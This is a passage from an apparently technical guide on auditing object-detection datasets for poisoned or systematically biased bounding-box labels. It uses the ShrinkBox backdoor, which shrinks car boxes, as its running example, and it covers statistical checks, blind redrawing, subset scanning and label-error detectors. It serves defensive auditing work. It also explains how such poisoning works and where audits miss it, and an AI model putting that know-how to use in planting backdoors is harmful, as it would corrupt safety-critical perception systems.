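The distance to a car is one of the most useful measurements that don't depend on the boxes. ShrinkBox shrinks each altered box to the height it would have if the car were 5 metres farther away. An auditor can calculate the distance that each box's height implies, subtract the measured distance and flag every box with a large positive difference.

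Shahzad and colleagues didn't test this check, so what follows is a new calculation from their published figures. Their curve predicted distance from box height with a mean absolute error of 1.69 metres. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\frac{1.69}{\sqrt{2/\pi}}\approx 2.12\ \text{metres}$$

The attack adds 5 metres to the distance that the curve gives for the original box, so an altered box's error is the original error plus 5 metres. With a limit of 5 metres, half of the 592 altered boxes, or about 300, are flagged. An unaltered box is flagged only if it is 2.36 standard deviations too far away. This happens to 0.9% of the roughly 14,200 unaltered boxes, which gives about 130 false alarms.

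| Flag boxes that imply at least | Altered boxes found, of 592 | False alarms, of 14,208 | Share of flagged boxes that are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m too much | 490 | 1,110 | 31% |
| 4 m too much | 400 | 420 | 49% |
| 5 m too much | 300 | 130 | 70% |
| 6 m too much | 190 | 33 | 85% |

At the 5-metre limit, a person would have to check about 430 boxes. A random sample of that size would contain only about 17 altered boxes. Penquitt and colleagues' annotators took 7.3 seconds on average to draw or check a KITTI box. At that speed, checking the flagged boxes would take less than an hour, compared with 30 hours for all 14,800.

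Averages over groups are even more sensitive. Suppose 40 of the 200 cars in a batch are altered. The average difference rises by 1 metre, while ordinary errors would move it by only about 0.15 metres. An auditor could easily spot this batch without knowing which of its boxes are false.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that errors are small and regular. Cars differ in height, and a car 10% lower than average seems 10% farther away, an error of 1.5 metres at 15 metres but 5 metres at 50. With a fixed limit, false alarms would therefore be concentrated among distant cars. If the standard deviation of the error were 7% of the distance, a 5-metre limit would flag about one in 13 cars with unaltered boxes at 50 metres, while at 15 metres a 2.5-metre limit would catch 99% of altered boxes with about 1% false alarms. A limit that grows with distance should work better than a fixed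 one.

The 1.69-metre figure also applies only to cars 10 to 60 metres away and fully inside the picture. When Shahzad and colleagues fitted the curve to the unfiltered dataset, the mean error was 3.04 metres. With errors that large, the 5-metre limit would produce about 1,350 false alarms instead of 130. Partly hidden cars can cause many of these false alarms, because a box around only the visible part may be too short and make the car seem farther away.

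Another weakness is that the curve is fitted to the suspect labels, so altered boxes shift it. If 4% of the boxes are altered, this hides only about 0.2 metres of the error, but if half were altered, the curve would shift by about 2.5 metres and the unaltered boxes would look too close. A curve from another dataset avoids this only if the camera and annotation rules match. Smaller changes are also harder to find. If the altered boxes implied only 2 extra metres, the 5-metre limit would catch about 8% of them.

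This check requires the measured distance to be accurate and independent of the box. Justo Miro and colleagues found timing errors in three-dimensional labels that reached 2.5 metres for moving vehicles, half the size of the effect in this example. If the same supplier provided both the boxes and the distances, someone could have altered both. The check also won't flag a box that is shifted sideways, because its height stays the same.

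### Known sizes and tracks over time

In three-dimensional data, an auditor can check sizes directly. For example, Freund and colleagues flag any person taller than 3 metres. Their false alarms included a construction vehicle with its excavator arm fully extended, and objects that seemed too large because the program that combined several laser scans had estimated their motion badly. Limits this wide catch gross errors but miss a car's box that is 10% too short.

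*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a system that learns the limits from existing labels instead. For features such as a box's volume or an object's speed between frames, Fixy estimates how common each value is. It gives unlikely values a high score, averages the scores for each object and ranks the most unusual objects first. A car moving at 300 miles per hour would be near the top. But if every label in the dataset shares the same error, Fixy learns that error as normal.

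In tests on two driving datasets labelled by commercial suppliers, Fixy found up to 75% of the errors, with up to twice the precision of hand-written rules. This is only weak evidence for the checks described here, because the tests mainly targeted missing objects, and Fixy also used a detector's predictions to find them.

Tracks can reveal smaller errors than size limits can. If a car 40 metres ahead gets 1 metre closer in each frame, its box should grow by about 3% from one frame to the next. If someone applied the ShrinkBox rule to a single frame, the box would become 9% shorter, then return to its expected size in the next frame. A van that briefly hides the car's wheels could cause the same change. If the attacker alters every frame, the box grows smoothly and only an outside measurement reveals the error.

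When several cameras record the same object, comparing their labels provides a similar check on names and attributes. Freund and colleagues flagged a trackside pole whose type was "structured" in one camera's labels and "solid" in another's. A person labeled in one camera's images but not in another's is also worth checking, although the second camera's view may be blocked.

### Provenance records and official guidance

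Many of these comparisons depend on provenance, the recorded history of each label. A useful record includes who drew the box and when, which tool and version of the instructions they used, whether a model proposed the box, and the box's coordinates before each edit. The project can identify annotators by number without revealing their names. If a public dataset lacks this information, the order of the label ID numbers may still show roughly which boxes people drew around the same time.

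*AI Data Security* (2025) is the most detailed official guidance on protecting these records. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. If someone changes even one coordinate, the code no longer matches. It also recommends digital signatures, which tie each version of the data to a person, both on the original and on any later version, signed by whoever made the change.

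The changes belong in an append-only log, where people can add entries but not remove them. A data buyer should inspect the dataset before accepting it and sign it on arrival. The training team should verify the database's certificate at the start of each training run. If verification fails, under the guidance they should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

For label audits, a hash is most useful against the attacker in Chan and colleagues' study, who alters a public dataset and puts the result online. The auditor has to get the correct hash from the original publisher, because an attacker can compute a new one for the altered file. Harmless changes, such as saving the same boxes in a different order, also break the match. A second hash, computed with the boxes in a fixed order, would distinguish reordering from changes to the boxes themselves.

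These checks do not prove that the labels were correct when signed. A contractor who plants a backdoor while annotating can sign the false labels with a valid key, and every later signature check will pass. If an auditor finds the false labels, they can use the signature to identify the contractor and examine the contractor's other work.

Some of the NSA guidance needs adapting for object detection. It recommends removing suspicious data points before training, but if an auditor removes a box and keeps the image, the object is left unlabelled and the detector may learn to ignore similar objects. The guidance also says that gradual changes in a deployed system's performance suggest ordinary drift, whereas abrupt changes suggest an attack. This is a poor rule for labels, since a new contractor can change box sizes abruptly and an attacker may have altered the data from the first day.

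NIST (2025), the agency's latest finished taxonomy of attacks, likewise recommends access controls and provenance records against targeted poisoning. It warns that methods for filtering out poisoned data work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition on November 9, 2026, open for comments until December 18. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks against agentic systems (AI that carries out tasks on its own), so it is unlikely to replace the 2025 edition's advice on training data for auditors of image labels.

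## Measuring a shift against independently drawn boxes

An auditor can find contradictions by searching the annotation file, but cannot tell from it where an object's edges really are. To measure a shift, the auditor has people redraw some of the boxes without seeing the existing ones, then subtracts one set of coordinates from the other. Fewer than a hundred new boxes may be enough to find a shift that affects every box, but finding one that affects only a small part of the data can take thousands, unless the auditor samples from that part.

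### Drawing the boxes again

The auditor first picks boxes at random from the annotation file, preferably no more than one per image. Boxes in the same image usually share an annotator, a camera and the same light, so their errors tend to be alike and each extra box adds less information. With five boxes per image and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the auditor needs 1.8 times as many boxes as with one per image to get the same precision. The correlation is worse in video because neighbouring frames are almost copies. Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues (2026) calculated confidence intervals in *RipBench*, a benchmark for spotting rip currents, by resampling whole videos instead of single frames.

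The people who redraw the boxes need to know which object to draw. A marked point on the object is enough, as in Penquitt and colleagues' study, but it shouldn't be the centre of the old box, because that would reveal the old box's position. Someone else can mark every object in the image, and a program can then choose the mark that falls inside the old box. Redrawing a sample of existing boxes can't find objects that have no box, so the auditor also has to sample whole images and have people draw a box around every object in them.

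Everyone should follow the same written rules for hidden parts, mirrors, open doors and anything else that could move an edge. If the dataset has published rules, the redrawing should follow those. In *AgroGround*, a benchmark built largely from photographs of plant diseases, Alshehhi, Han and Anwer (2026) measured agreement between two annotators with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The score was 0.755 at first. It rose to 0.789 after they specified when to box single spots and when to box the whole leaf, and had half of the images annotated again.

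The drawing tool also needs testing. Alshehhi and colleagues mention that their tool moved coordinates by a pixel or two on export, so an auditor using it could find a one-pixel shift in labels that have none. Drawing and exporting a few boxes with known coordinates before the audit would reveal the fault.

### Why people must not see the old boxes

People tend to agree with an existing box when asked whether it is right, although checking boxes this way would be quicker. Penquitt and colleagues measured this tendency for class names. In their main task, annotators saw a box with a proposed class and could accept it or choose another. For comparison, 11 people labelled 1,000 random objects from each dataset with no class proposed. In COCO they did this for each group of related classes. The objects came in mixed order so that nobody could get into the habit of giving the same answer.

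The effect was largest for COCO's kitchen objects, where showing the proposed class raised its share of the votes from 73% to 90%. For accessories such as handbags, the share rose from 77% to 91%. The effect was about 6 percentage points in Cityscapes and absent in KITTI, so an auditor can't assume that a figure from one dataset applies to another.

Correcting for the bias afterwards is only partly successful. Penquitt and colleagues used a model from *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023), which found that the chance $A$ of accepting a proposed class rises almost in a straight line with $P$, the probability of that class in labels collected without proposals:

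$$A=\delta+(1-\delta)P$$

The original formula uses an upper limit slightly below 1 instead of the 1. If $\delta$ is 0.3, people accept a class 30% of the time even when nobody would have chosen it unprompted. With this model or a simpler version, Penquitt and colleagues reduced the bias from 16.8 to 7.2 points for kitchen objects, but only from 6.1 to 5.5 in Cityscapes.

Their annotators took about twice as long without proposals. *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023) recommends avoiding proposals unless they make the work about three times as fast, because a smaller saving doesn't make up for the work of undoing the bias. By that rule, proposals wouldn't have been worthwhile here for anyone who needed unbiased labels.

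The evidence on box positions is less direct. In AgroGround, the annotator reviewed a detector's boxes, keeping 66.7%, deleting 30.7% and adjusting only 2.6%. The final boxes that came from the detector had an average IoU of 0.988 with its original boxes, much higher than two people usually reach when they draw the same object separately. Any consistent error in the kept boxes therefore entered the benchmark almost unchanged. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* describes similar behaviour among volunteers who checked pre-drawn boxes around vehicles. About 1.6% of their annotations moved a box, while 6.7% deleted one.

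These figures don't prove that people overlooked errors, since most of the proposals may have been accurate. Alshehhi and colleagues had a second annotator label a sample, half with proposals and half without. Agreement with the first annotator was almost the same in both halves, with F1 scores of 0.797 and 0.781. But two boxes count as agreeing if their IoU is at least 0.5, so a small consistent shift would hardly affect the score. The first annotator had also seen proposals for every image.

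Asking people to accept or reject a box has a similar weakness. In *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (2016), five annotators learned the IoU criterion from examples and then judged boxes at 1.6 seconds per box. They leaned slightly towards accepting boxes with an IoU near the 0.5 threshold. The method is fast enough for finding gross errors but doesn't help measure a shift of a few pixels.

### Calculating and matching the errors

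For each edge, the auditor subtracts the new position from the old one. If $e_L$ and $e_R$ are the errors of the left and right edges, the errors in width and horizontal position are

$$e_{\text{width}}=e_R-e_L,\qquad e_{\text{centre}}=\frac{e_L+e_R}{2}$$

and the top and bottom edges give height and vertical position in the same way. Suppose the old box runs from x = 104 to x = 197 and the new one from x = 100 to x = 200. The edge errors are +4 and −3, so the old box is 7 pixels too narrow and its centre is half a pixel too far right. It is useful to record every error both in pixels and as a fraction of box size, because software faults tend to be constant in pixels and drawing habits tend to grow with the object.

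Many quality checks measure the size of an annotation error but not its direction. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for detecting shadows from above, has this flaw in an otherwise well-designed check. The project mixes five images with expert-checked outlines into each annotator's work, and the annotator can't tell them from the rest. It accepts a batch if the average IoU on those five is at least 0.90. An annotator whose shapes were always 5% too short and 5% too narrow would have an IoU of about 0.90 and could pass every time.

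In *Localization of Candidate Kikuchi Regions in RHEED Images* (2026), two people independently redrew the outlines of faint features in 15 electron-diffraction images. The original outlines had an IoU of 0.40 and 0.41 with the two new sets, which had an IoU of 0.55 with each other. IoU doesn't show the direction of an error, so a low score alone can't distinguish careless outlines from systematically small ones. Here, about 85% of the original area lay inside the new outlines but covered only 43% to 44% of the new area. The originals therefore had only about half the area of either new set, while the two new sets differed in total area by less than 3%. Four models produced outlines that were too narrow in the same way, as one would expect if they had learned from the original labels.

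When the auditor has marked each object with a point, each new box is already matched to an old one. If people instead redraw all the boxes in an image, the program has to match them, usually by pairing the boxes with the highest IoU first and stopping at a threshold such as 0.5. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2026) compared this procedure with three others on artificial labels modelled on human disagreement and found that it recovered the correct pairs best overall.

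A strict matching threshold can exclude badly shrunken boxes here too. For example, suppose four ShrinkBox labels on cars at 10, 20, 40 and 60 metres are 33%, 20%, 11% and 8% too short, for an average error of −18%. A threshold of 0.5 excludes the first label, leaving an average of −13%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 also excludes the second, leaving −9.5%.

No single IoU threshold suits every dataset. As Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst raised the threshold, unmatched boxes began to outnumber the errors in matched pairs at about 0.75 for everyday objects in the LVIS dataset, but at about 0.25 for findings in chest X-rays. It is sensible to pair boxes with an IoU as low as 0.1 and have someone inspect those left unmatched. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst's matching also gives priority to boxes of the same class, which works well for measuring agreement. An auditor searching for renamed boxes should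 match by position alone, because otherwise the partner of a renamed box could be paired with a neighbouring box instead.

### How far apart two careful people draw

Any disagreement between the old and new boxes includes ordinary human variation, so the auditor needs to know how large that variation is. Published figures for it depend heavily on the object. In Dumitriu and colleagues' blind test, two experts each re-annotated 200 video frames that the other had annotated. *ChildGaze* (2026) compared two annotators' boxes around faces and hands. Two studies used sharp-edged objects on a computer screen. *TargetFinder* (2026) had three people re-label buttons and other controls, and *MedSPOT* (2026) had three people independently box parts of medical software. *Prompting with the human-touch* (2026) compared people's boxes around bones and implants in CT scans with boxes that a program had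 extracted from reference annotations.

| Study | Objects | Agreement (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Dumitriu and colleagues | Rip currents | Median 0.81; 68% of pairs above 0.75 |
| *ChildGaze* | Faces and hands | Mean 0.81; 0.66 for children's left hands, 0.87 for adults' right hands, best agreement on faces |
| *TargetFinder* | Desktop controls | Mean of 0.85 on one image, 0.96 on another |
| *MedSPOT* | Parts of medical software | Mean 0.87; over 98% of pairs above 0.75 |
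| *Prompting with the human-touch* | Bones and implants | Median of 0.84 for one annotator, 0.93 for another |

These values can be converted to approximate edge errors. If the differences on the four edges are independent and normally distributed, the average IoU of two roughly square boxes is about $1-3.2s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference on each edge as a fraction of box size. An IoU of 0.87 then means $s$ is about 4%, or 3 pixels on a 75-pixel box. At an IoU of 0.81, $s$ is about 6%.

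Real differences are less regular than this. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst analysed boxes that several people had drawn independently in three datasets and found that extreme differences were much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Displacements were larger for larger objects and mostly horizontal or vertical, perhaps because misjudging a single edge moves the centre of the box along only one axis.

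Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst modelled how much two people's boxes differ in size, but not whether one person consistently draws smaller ones. *Prompting with the human-touch* is more useful to an auditor because it plots each annotator's average horizontal and vertical offset for each kind of bone or implant. An auditor can't measure such offsets from Penquitt and colleagues' new labels, because the second annotator saw the first one's box and could correct it.

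### Sample sizes for an overall shift

To detect a shift of $\delta$ pixels in the average, the number of boxes an auditor needs is about

$$n=\left(\frac{(z_1+z_2)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between old and new edges. The value $z_1$ is 1.96 if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and $z_2$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With $\sigma$ = 3 pixels and $\delta$ = 1 pixel, $n$ is 71.

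The 3-pixel standard deviation has to include the variation in both the old and new boxes. If each set had a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the standard deviation of the difference would be 4.2 pixels, and the auditor would need 142 boxes instead of 71. Even 142 boxes are not much work. Penquitt and colleagues' annotators took about 7 seconds to draw or review a KITTI box, while *From Label Error Detection to Correction* reports 44 seconds to find and box a pedestrian. At those speeds, 71 boxes take between 9 minutes and an hour, and 142 take twice as long.

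A shift that affects few boxes barely moves the average. The main ShrinkBox experiment altered 592 of 35,450 boxes (1.67%). If each altered box had an edge 10 pixels out of place, the average would move by only 0.17 pixels. Detecting this takes about 2,500 boxes according to the formula. The altered boxes also add to the overall spread, which raises the number to about 3,000.

A much smaller sample will probably contain an altered box. The chance that $n$ random boxes include at least one is $1-(1-0.0167)^n$, which reaches 95% at 178 boxes. Whether an auditor would recognise the altered box depends on how honest errors are distributed. An error of 10 pixels is more than three standard deviations, so if honest errors followed a normal distribution, only about 0.15 of the 178 boxes would be expected to have one that large on a given edge. If they instead followed a Student's t distribution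 with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, which produces extreme values like those Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst describe, about two honest boxes would be that far off on each edge. The altered box would then be one of several bad ones, and the auditor would need another reason to suspect it.

### Searching for a shift in part of the data

The altered boxes are much easier to detect when they are grouped separately from the others. The auditor can group the sampled boxes by anything known about them, such as class, size, annotator, batch, camera, time of day and nearby objects. An image model can add further groups by clustering pictures that look alike. The auditor then calculates the average signed error for each group and compares it with that of the rest of the sample.

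Testing many groups produces false alarms. At a 5% level, about 50 of 1,000 groups would look suspicious in clean data. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 1,000 groups is tested at a 0.005% level. This raises $z_1$ from 1.96 to 4.06. The table shows how many boxes from the affected group the auditor then needs, again with noise of 3 pixels and an 80% chance of detection.

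| Shift in the group | One test | 1,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 71 | 216 | 357 |
| 3 pixels | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| 5 pixels | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 10 pixels | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Three boxes from the affected group can reveal a shift that would take about 3,000 boxes to find in the overall average. Even a million tests would raise the requirement only to four boxes. Testing all four edges separately also has little effect, raising the requirement from nine boxes to ten for a 5-pixel shift and 1,000 groups.

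Getting those boxes into the sample is harder. If the group makes up 1.67% of the dataset, a random sample needs about 375 boxes for a 95% chance of including at least three from it. The auditor can instead deliberately draw a few boxes from every group. This takes fewer drawings than it seems to, because one box can count towards many groups at once, such as "car", "night", "annotator 7" and "next to a bus". But this sample contains too many rare objects, so the auditor has to weight the boxes by how common they are before estimating the overall shift.

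The group also has to match the condition under which boxes are shifted. If only half of its boxes have the 10-pixel shift, the auditor needs about 12 boxes instead of three. If the group is "all cars" and 4% of cars are altered, the average shift is back to 0.4 pixels.

Extreme errors are a bigger problem for group averages than for the overall average. With three boxes per group and 1,000 tests, a group looks suspicious if its average error exceeds about 7 pixels, so a single honest mistake of 21 pixels is enough to flag it. With the t distribution above, at least three or four groups in 1,000 would exceed the limit by chance, although the correction is supposed to allow only 0.05. The auditor should therefore treat a result from three boxes as a reason to investigate and have people redraw ten or twenty more from the same group. The new boxes need only one test, because the auditor has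 already chosen the group.

Noise also differs between groups. *ChildGaze* found much poorer agreement on children's hands than on adults', so the same average error is weaker evidence of a shift for the children. Dividing each error by the usual spread for that group makes the comparison fairer.

The search can't find a condition that isn't in the table. If the condition were as obscure as the weighted sum of corner pixels in one of the clean-image attacks, the altered boxes would be spread over many groups and would raise each group's average only slightly.

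A random sample can miss a rare condition even when the auditor thinks to check for it. If a sample of $n$ boxes contains no altered ones, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that altered boxes make up less than about $3/n$ of the dataset. For 178 boxes, that is 1.7%. People under umbrellas, the condition in Zhao and colleagues' attack, account for about 0.4% of COCO's boxes, so the auditor needs about 700 random boxes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For a condition that affects one box in 10,000, the auditor needs 30,000.

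### Letting a program look for the group

Testing each column separately can miss a shift that depends on a combination, such as two annotators' work on small signs at night. There are too many combinations to test them all, since 20 annotators alone can form more than a million different groups. Subset scanning methods find the most unusual group without checking every one.

The scan gives each group a score for how far its results depart from what is normal. *Model-free feature selection to facilitate automatic discovery of divergent subgroups* (2022) uses this one for yes-or-no outcomes:

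$$F(S)=\max_q\left[\log(q)\sum_{i\in S}y_i-N_S\log(1-\mu+q\mu)\right]$$

In an audit, $y_i$ could be 1 if old box $i$ is more than 10% shorter than the new one, and 0 otherwise. $N_S$ is the number of boxes in group $S$, and $\mu$ is the expected share of short boxes. The factor $q$ multiplies the odds of a short box, and the scan picks the value of $q$ that best fits the group.

Suppose 5% of boxes are normally that short. A group of 20 boxes with 8 short ones scores 11.1. A group of 200 with 20 short ones scores only 4.1 despite having more short boxes, because 10% is much closer to normal than 40%. A single short box scores 3.0. The score depends on both how unusual a group is and how many boxes support the finding.

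Turning each error into a yes or no discards its size. If the noise is normally distributed, the equivalent score for signed errors is $n\bar e^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\bar e$ is the average error of the $n$ boxes in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Three boxes with an average error of 10 pixels and a $\sigma$ of 3 pixels score 16.7.

The search is fast because the program can rank annotators by average inward error, and such scores guarantee that the best set for an inward shift is everyone above some cutoff in the ranking. With 20 annotators, there are only 20 sets to check. *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021) explains that search time therefore grows in proportion to the number of values instead of exponentially. With several columns, the program finds the best values for one column while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next, repeating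 until the score stops rising. This may miss the best group, so it helps to restart from several random groups.

The top score will be fairly high even in clean data, because the scan searches so many groups. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) deals with this by simulating clean data and scanning them the same way. A box auditor could shuffle the measured errors among the sampled boxes 1,000 times and record the highest score after each shuffle. If the real score is higher than at least 950 of these, it is significant at the 5% level. Shuffling uses the actual errors, including extreme ones, so it avoids the false alarms that come from assuming a normal distribution. The auditor should still adjust for noisier classes before shuffling.

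*Model-free feature selection* also lists what to report about a group that a scan has flagged, including its size, its defining features, how much higher its odds are, and the confidence interval. Size matters most in a label audit because it limits how many more boxes people can redraw from the group to confirm the finding.

Researchers developed subset scanning for other problems. *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* mentions disease outbreaks, biased classifiers and clinical trials, and *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) applies it to predictions about protected groups of people. There seems to be no published test of it on signed box errors. A scan also can't search on an attribute that has no column in the data, or flag a group that has no examples in the sample, such as signs at night.

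The nearest evidence from object detection comes from Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, who simulated groups of annotators following two different conventions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The score was noticeably lower when six annotators were split three against three than when five agreed and one deviated. The overall score can therefore be good even when one annotator follows a different convention, so an auditor should recalculate it for each annotator. The score also counts two boxes as agreeing if they have the same class and overlap enough, so a small shift lowers it only if the matching threshold is high.

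### Whose boxes to trust

The reference boxes also contain errors. Experts are the obvious choice for objects that are hard to recognise, though the two rip-current experts still disagreed substantially about where the edges were. For an ordinary car, expertise probably matters less than following the rules carefully. A short trial can identify unsuitable annotators. In *Prompting with the human-touch*, one annotator had a median IoU of 0.53 with the reference boxes for shin implants, while another had 0.85.

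To measure a shift, it is more efficient to draw more objects once each than to have three people draw each box and average the results. Suppose the old and new boxes contribute equally to the 3 pixels of noise. With three drawings per object, the auditor needs 48 objects instead of 71, but 144 drawings instead of 71. It is also better to divide the objects at random among several people. If one person redraws everything, that person's habit looks like a shift in the old labels. With several people, the auditor can compare their averages and see whether they agree on the direction. Repeated drawings are useful when the auditor needs to decide whether one particular box is wrong.

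Averaging also fails if annotators don't draw their boxes independently. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of traffic-camera images, averages boxes from three to nine annotators per image. But the annotators all started from the same pre-drawn boxes, so if most of them left an edge where it was, any error in that edge would remain in the average.

Another dataset can serve as a reference only if it follows the same annotation rules, and it usually doesn't. Kennerlev and colleagues' Label-Aligned Transfer (LAT) converts labels from one dataset's style to another's. They first train a separate detector on each dataset, then run each detector on the other datasets' images. A second model takes these predictions and the original labels, and learns from their overlap which classes and boxes correspond. It can then label every image in the style of one chosen dataset.

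Detectors trained on the converted labels scored up to 4.8 AP points higher than those trained with earlier methods that also use predicted labels. This is indirect evidence that the conversion works. No image had human labels in two styles, so there were no human-drawn boxes in the target style to compare the converted boxes with directly.

LAT can't distinguish an annotation convention from an error, which limits its use in an audit. If every box in a suspect dataset is 5% too small, the model learns small boxes as part of that dataset's style. Converting a trusted dataset to that style would shrink its boxes, but they would also shrink if the suspect dataset's rules excluded wing mirrors. The conversion can show where two datasets differ, but someone has to read the annotation rules or look at the images to find out why.

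A more direct test is to repeat the measurement on objects that get the same box under either set of labeling rules. For a fully visible car with nothing sticking out, a box around the visible part is the same as a box around the whole car. If the old labels are too small only on partly hidden cars, the likely cause is a different rule. If they are equally small on fully visible cars, the difference comes from habit, software or tampering.

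Segmentation models, which outline an object pixel by pixel, can produce reference boxes with almost no effort. The auditor takes the smallest rectangle that contains the outline. This again introduces a convention, as the rip-current labels show. Dumitriu and colleagues had experts draw boxes by hand and also calculated boxes from the same experts' outlines. The calculated boxes typically covered 20% more area, and at least 43% more for a tenth of the currents. The difference was deliberate, because the hand-drawn boxes were meant to include only the clearest part of the current.

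If both boxes have the same proportions, 20% more area makes the calculated box 9.5% taller and wider. An auditor who used the calculated box as the reference would find the hand-drawn box 9% too short, which is slightly more than ShrinkBox shortens the label of a car 60 metres away. The difference should be smaller for cars because they have sharper outlines than currents, but an aerial or a shadow can also enlarge the calculated box. Because the outermost pixels of the outline set the box's edges, a single stray pixel is enough to push an edge outward.

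Many segmentation models need a hint about which object to outline. A point on the object is safer than the old box, because the model may follow the old box's edges and its output would then not be independent. The model may also have learned from the dataset under audit. To measure its bias, the auditor can compare its boxes on a hundred or so objects with boxes that people drew without seeing the old ones. A bias that is the same everywhere cancels out when the auditor compares groups, so the model is most useful for finding conditional shifts. It can also process the whole dataset, which gives even rare groups enough boxes. But it may perform worse in the dark or on unusual objects. If it flags a shift in the night images, people should redraw some of those boxes before the auditor concludes that the labels are at fault.

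## Ranking suspect labels with a trained detector

People can redraw a few thousand boxes at most, but a trained detector can draw boxes on every image in a dataset. A program can then rank the labels by how much they disagree with the detector's predictions, so reviewers see the most suspicious ones first. This technique, called label error detection, works fairly well for isolated mistakes, such as a bus labelled "car", but much less well for consistent errors, because a detector trained on the suspect labels tends to repeat those errors.

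*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) breaks such methods down into three choices: how to gather predictions, how to measure their disagreement with the labels, and how to combine the measurements into one score. For boxes, whether a method can detect a small shift depends largely on how it measures disagreement.

### Loss inspection

The loss that guides a detector's training can also measure how suspicious a label is. Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, developed this idea for two-stage detectors. The first stage of such a detector proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second adjusts each box and names its class. The program compares the output of both stages with the labels and adds up four losses for each box:

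$$\text{score}=L^{(1)}_{\text{object}}+L^{(1)}_{\text{box}}+L^{(2)}_{\text{class}}+L^{(2)}_{\text{box}}$$

The numbers in brackets refer to the stages. The program also adds every label to the first stage's proposals, so even a label on empty road gets a score.

If a label is missing, the detector's first stage predicts an object with high confidence where none is labeled, which raises the object loss. A wrong class name raises the class loss, and a label where there is no object raises both the object and class losses. A misplaced box raises the two box losses.

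These terms differ greatly in size. The class loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the detector gives to the labelled class. If a car has the label "truck" and the detector gives "truck" a probability of 2%, the loss is 3.9. The box loss for each coordinate is

$$\ell(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/2 & \text{if } |x|<1\\ |x|-1/2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the scaled difference between label and prediction. With the scaling that Faster R-CNN usually uses, a label 10% too narrow and 10% too short adds only about 0.28. Slightly shrunken boxes therefore rank far below wrong names, and an auditor who is looking for them should rank by the box losses alone.

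### Separate scores for each kind of error

Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023), in *ObjectLab*, score badly placed, misnamed and missing boxes separately. Their method needs only a detector's final output, so it works with any detector. It measures how similar two boxes are by

$$\text{sim}(A,B)=0.1\,e^{-d/0.1}+0.9\,\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the boxes' corner coordinates, expressed as fractions of the image size. The first term breaks ties between boxes that don't overlap. All scores run from 0 to 1, and a low score is suspicious.

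| Error | What receives a score | How the program scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly placed | Each label | Similarity to the nearest overlapping prediction of the same class, or 1 if there is none |
| Wrong class | Each label | 1 minus its highest similarity to a prediction of another class with confidence above 0.95, or 1 if there is none |
| Missing | Each prediction with confidence above 0.95 | From the prediction's confidence and its similarity to the nearest label of the same class |

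The program then combines the scores $q_i$ of all boxes in an image into a weighted average that gives low scores more weight:

$$\bar q=\frac{\sum_i q_i\,e^{1-q_i}}{\sum_i e^{1-q_i}}$$

ObjectLab does this for each kind of error and takes the geometric mean of the three results as the image's score. Combining the scores nearly hides small shifts. Suppose nine labels in an image have a placement score of 0.90 and a tenth, drawn 5% too tight on every side, scores about 0.81. The combined placement score is 0.89, compared with 0.90 if all ten were equally good. An auditor looking for shifts should keep the score of each box and record the direction of each difference, which ObjectLab ignores.

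### Learning from artificial errors

Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, trained a network to recognise bad labels. They took a dataset's labels and altered about one in five at random by deleting it, renaming it or adding a false label beside it. The network learned to mark the altered places from the image, a drawing of the altered labels, an ordinary detector's predictions and a map of the differences between those labels and predictions. To audit a dataset, they run the same network on its original labels.

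This method has two weaknesses for finding backdoors and systematic shifts. The artificial errors didn't include moved or resized boxes, and training treats the original labels as correct, so the network learns to accept any consistent error they contain. In one test, on object outlines in Cityscapes, leaving out the image itself slightly improved the results. The network seems to rely mainly on comparing labels with predictions, which would make it hard to find an error that both share.

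### Keeping the label out of training

Neural networks can memorise wrong labels. If a detector has memorised a car labelled "truck" during training, it may give "truck" a probability of 99%, so the loss on that label is only 0.01. A detector that had not trained on that label might give "truck" 2%, for a loss of 3.9. Memorising a badly drawn box also lowers its loss, because the detector's predicted box then matches the label, including any misplaced edge.

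Tkachenko and colleagues avoid this with five-fold cross-validation. They divide the images into five parts, called folds, and train five copies of the detector, each on four of the folds. Each copy then makes predictions only for the fold left out of its training, so every label is compared with predictions from a copy that was not trained on it.

Splitting video into folds takes more care, because almost identical frames of the same car can end up in different folds. For KITTI, Schubert and colleagues kept whole scenes together, using 16 for training and five for checking.

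### From artificial errors to real ones

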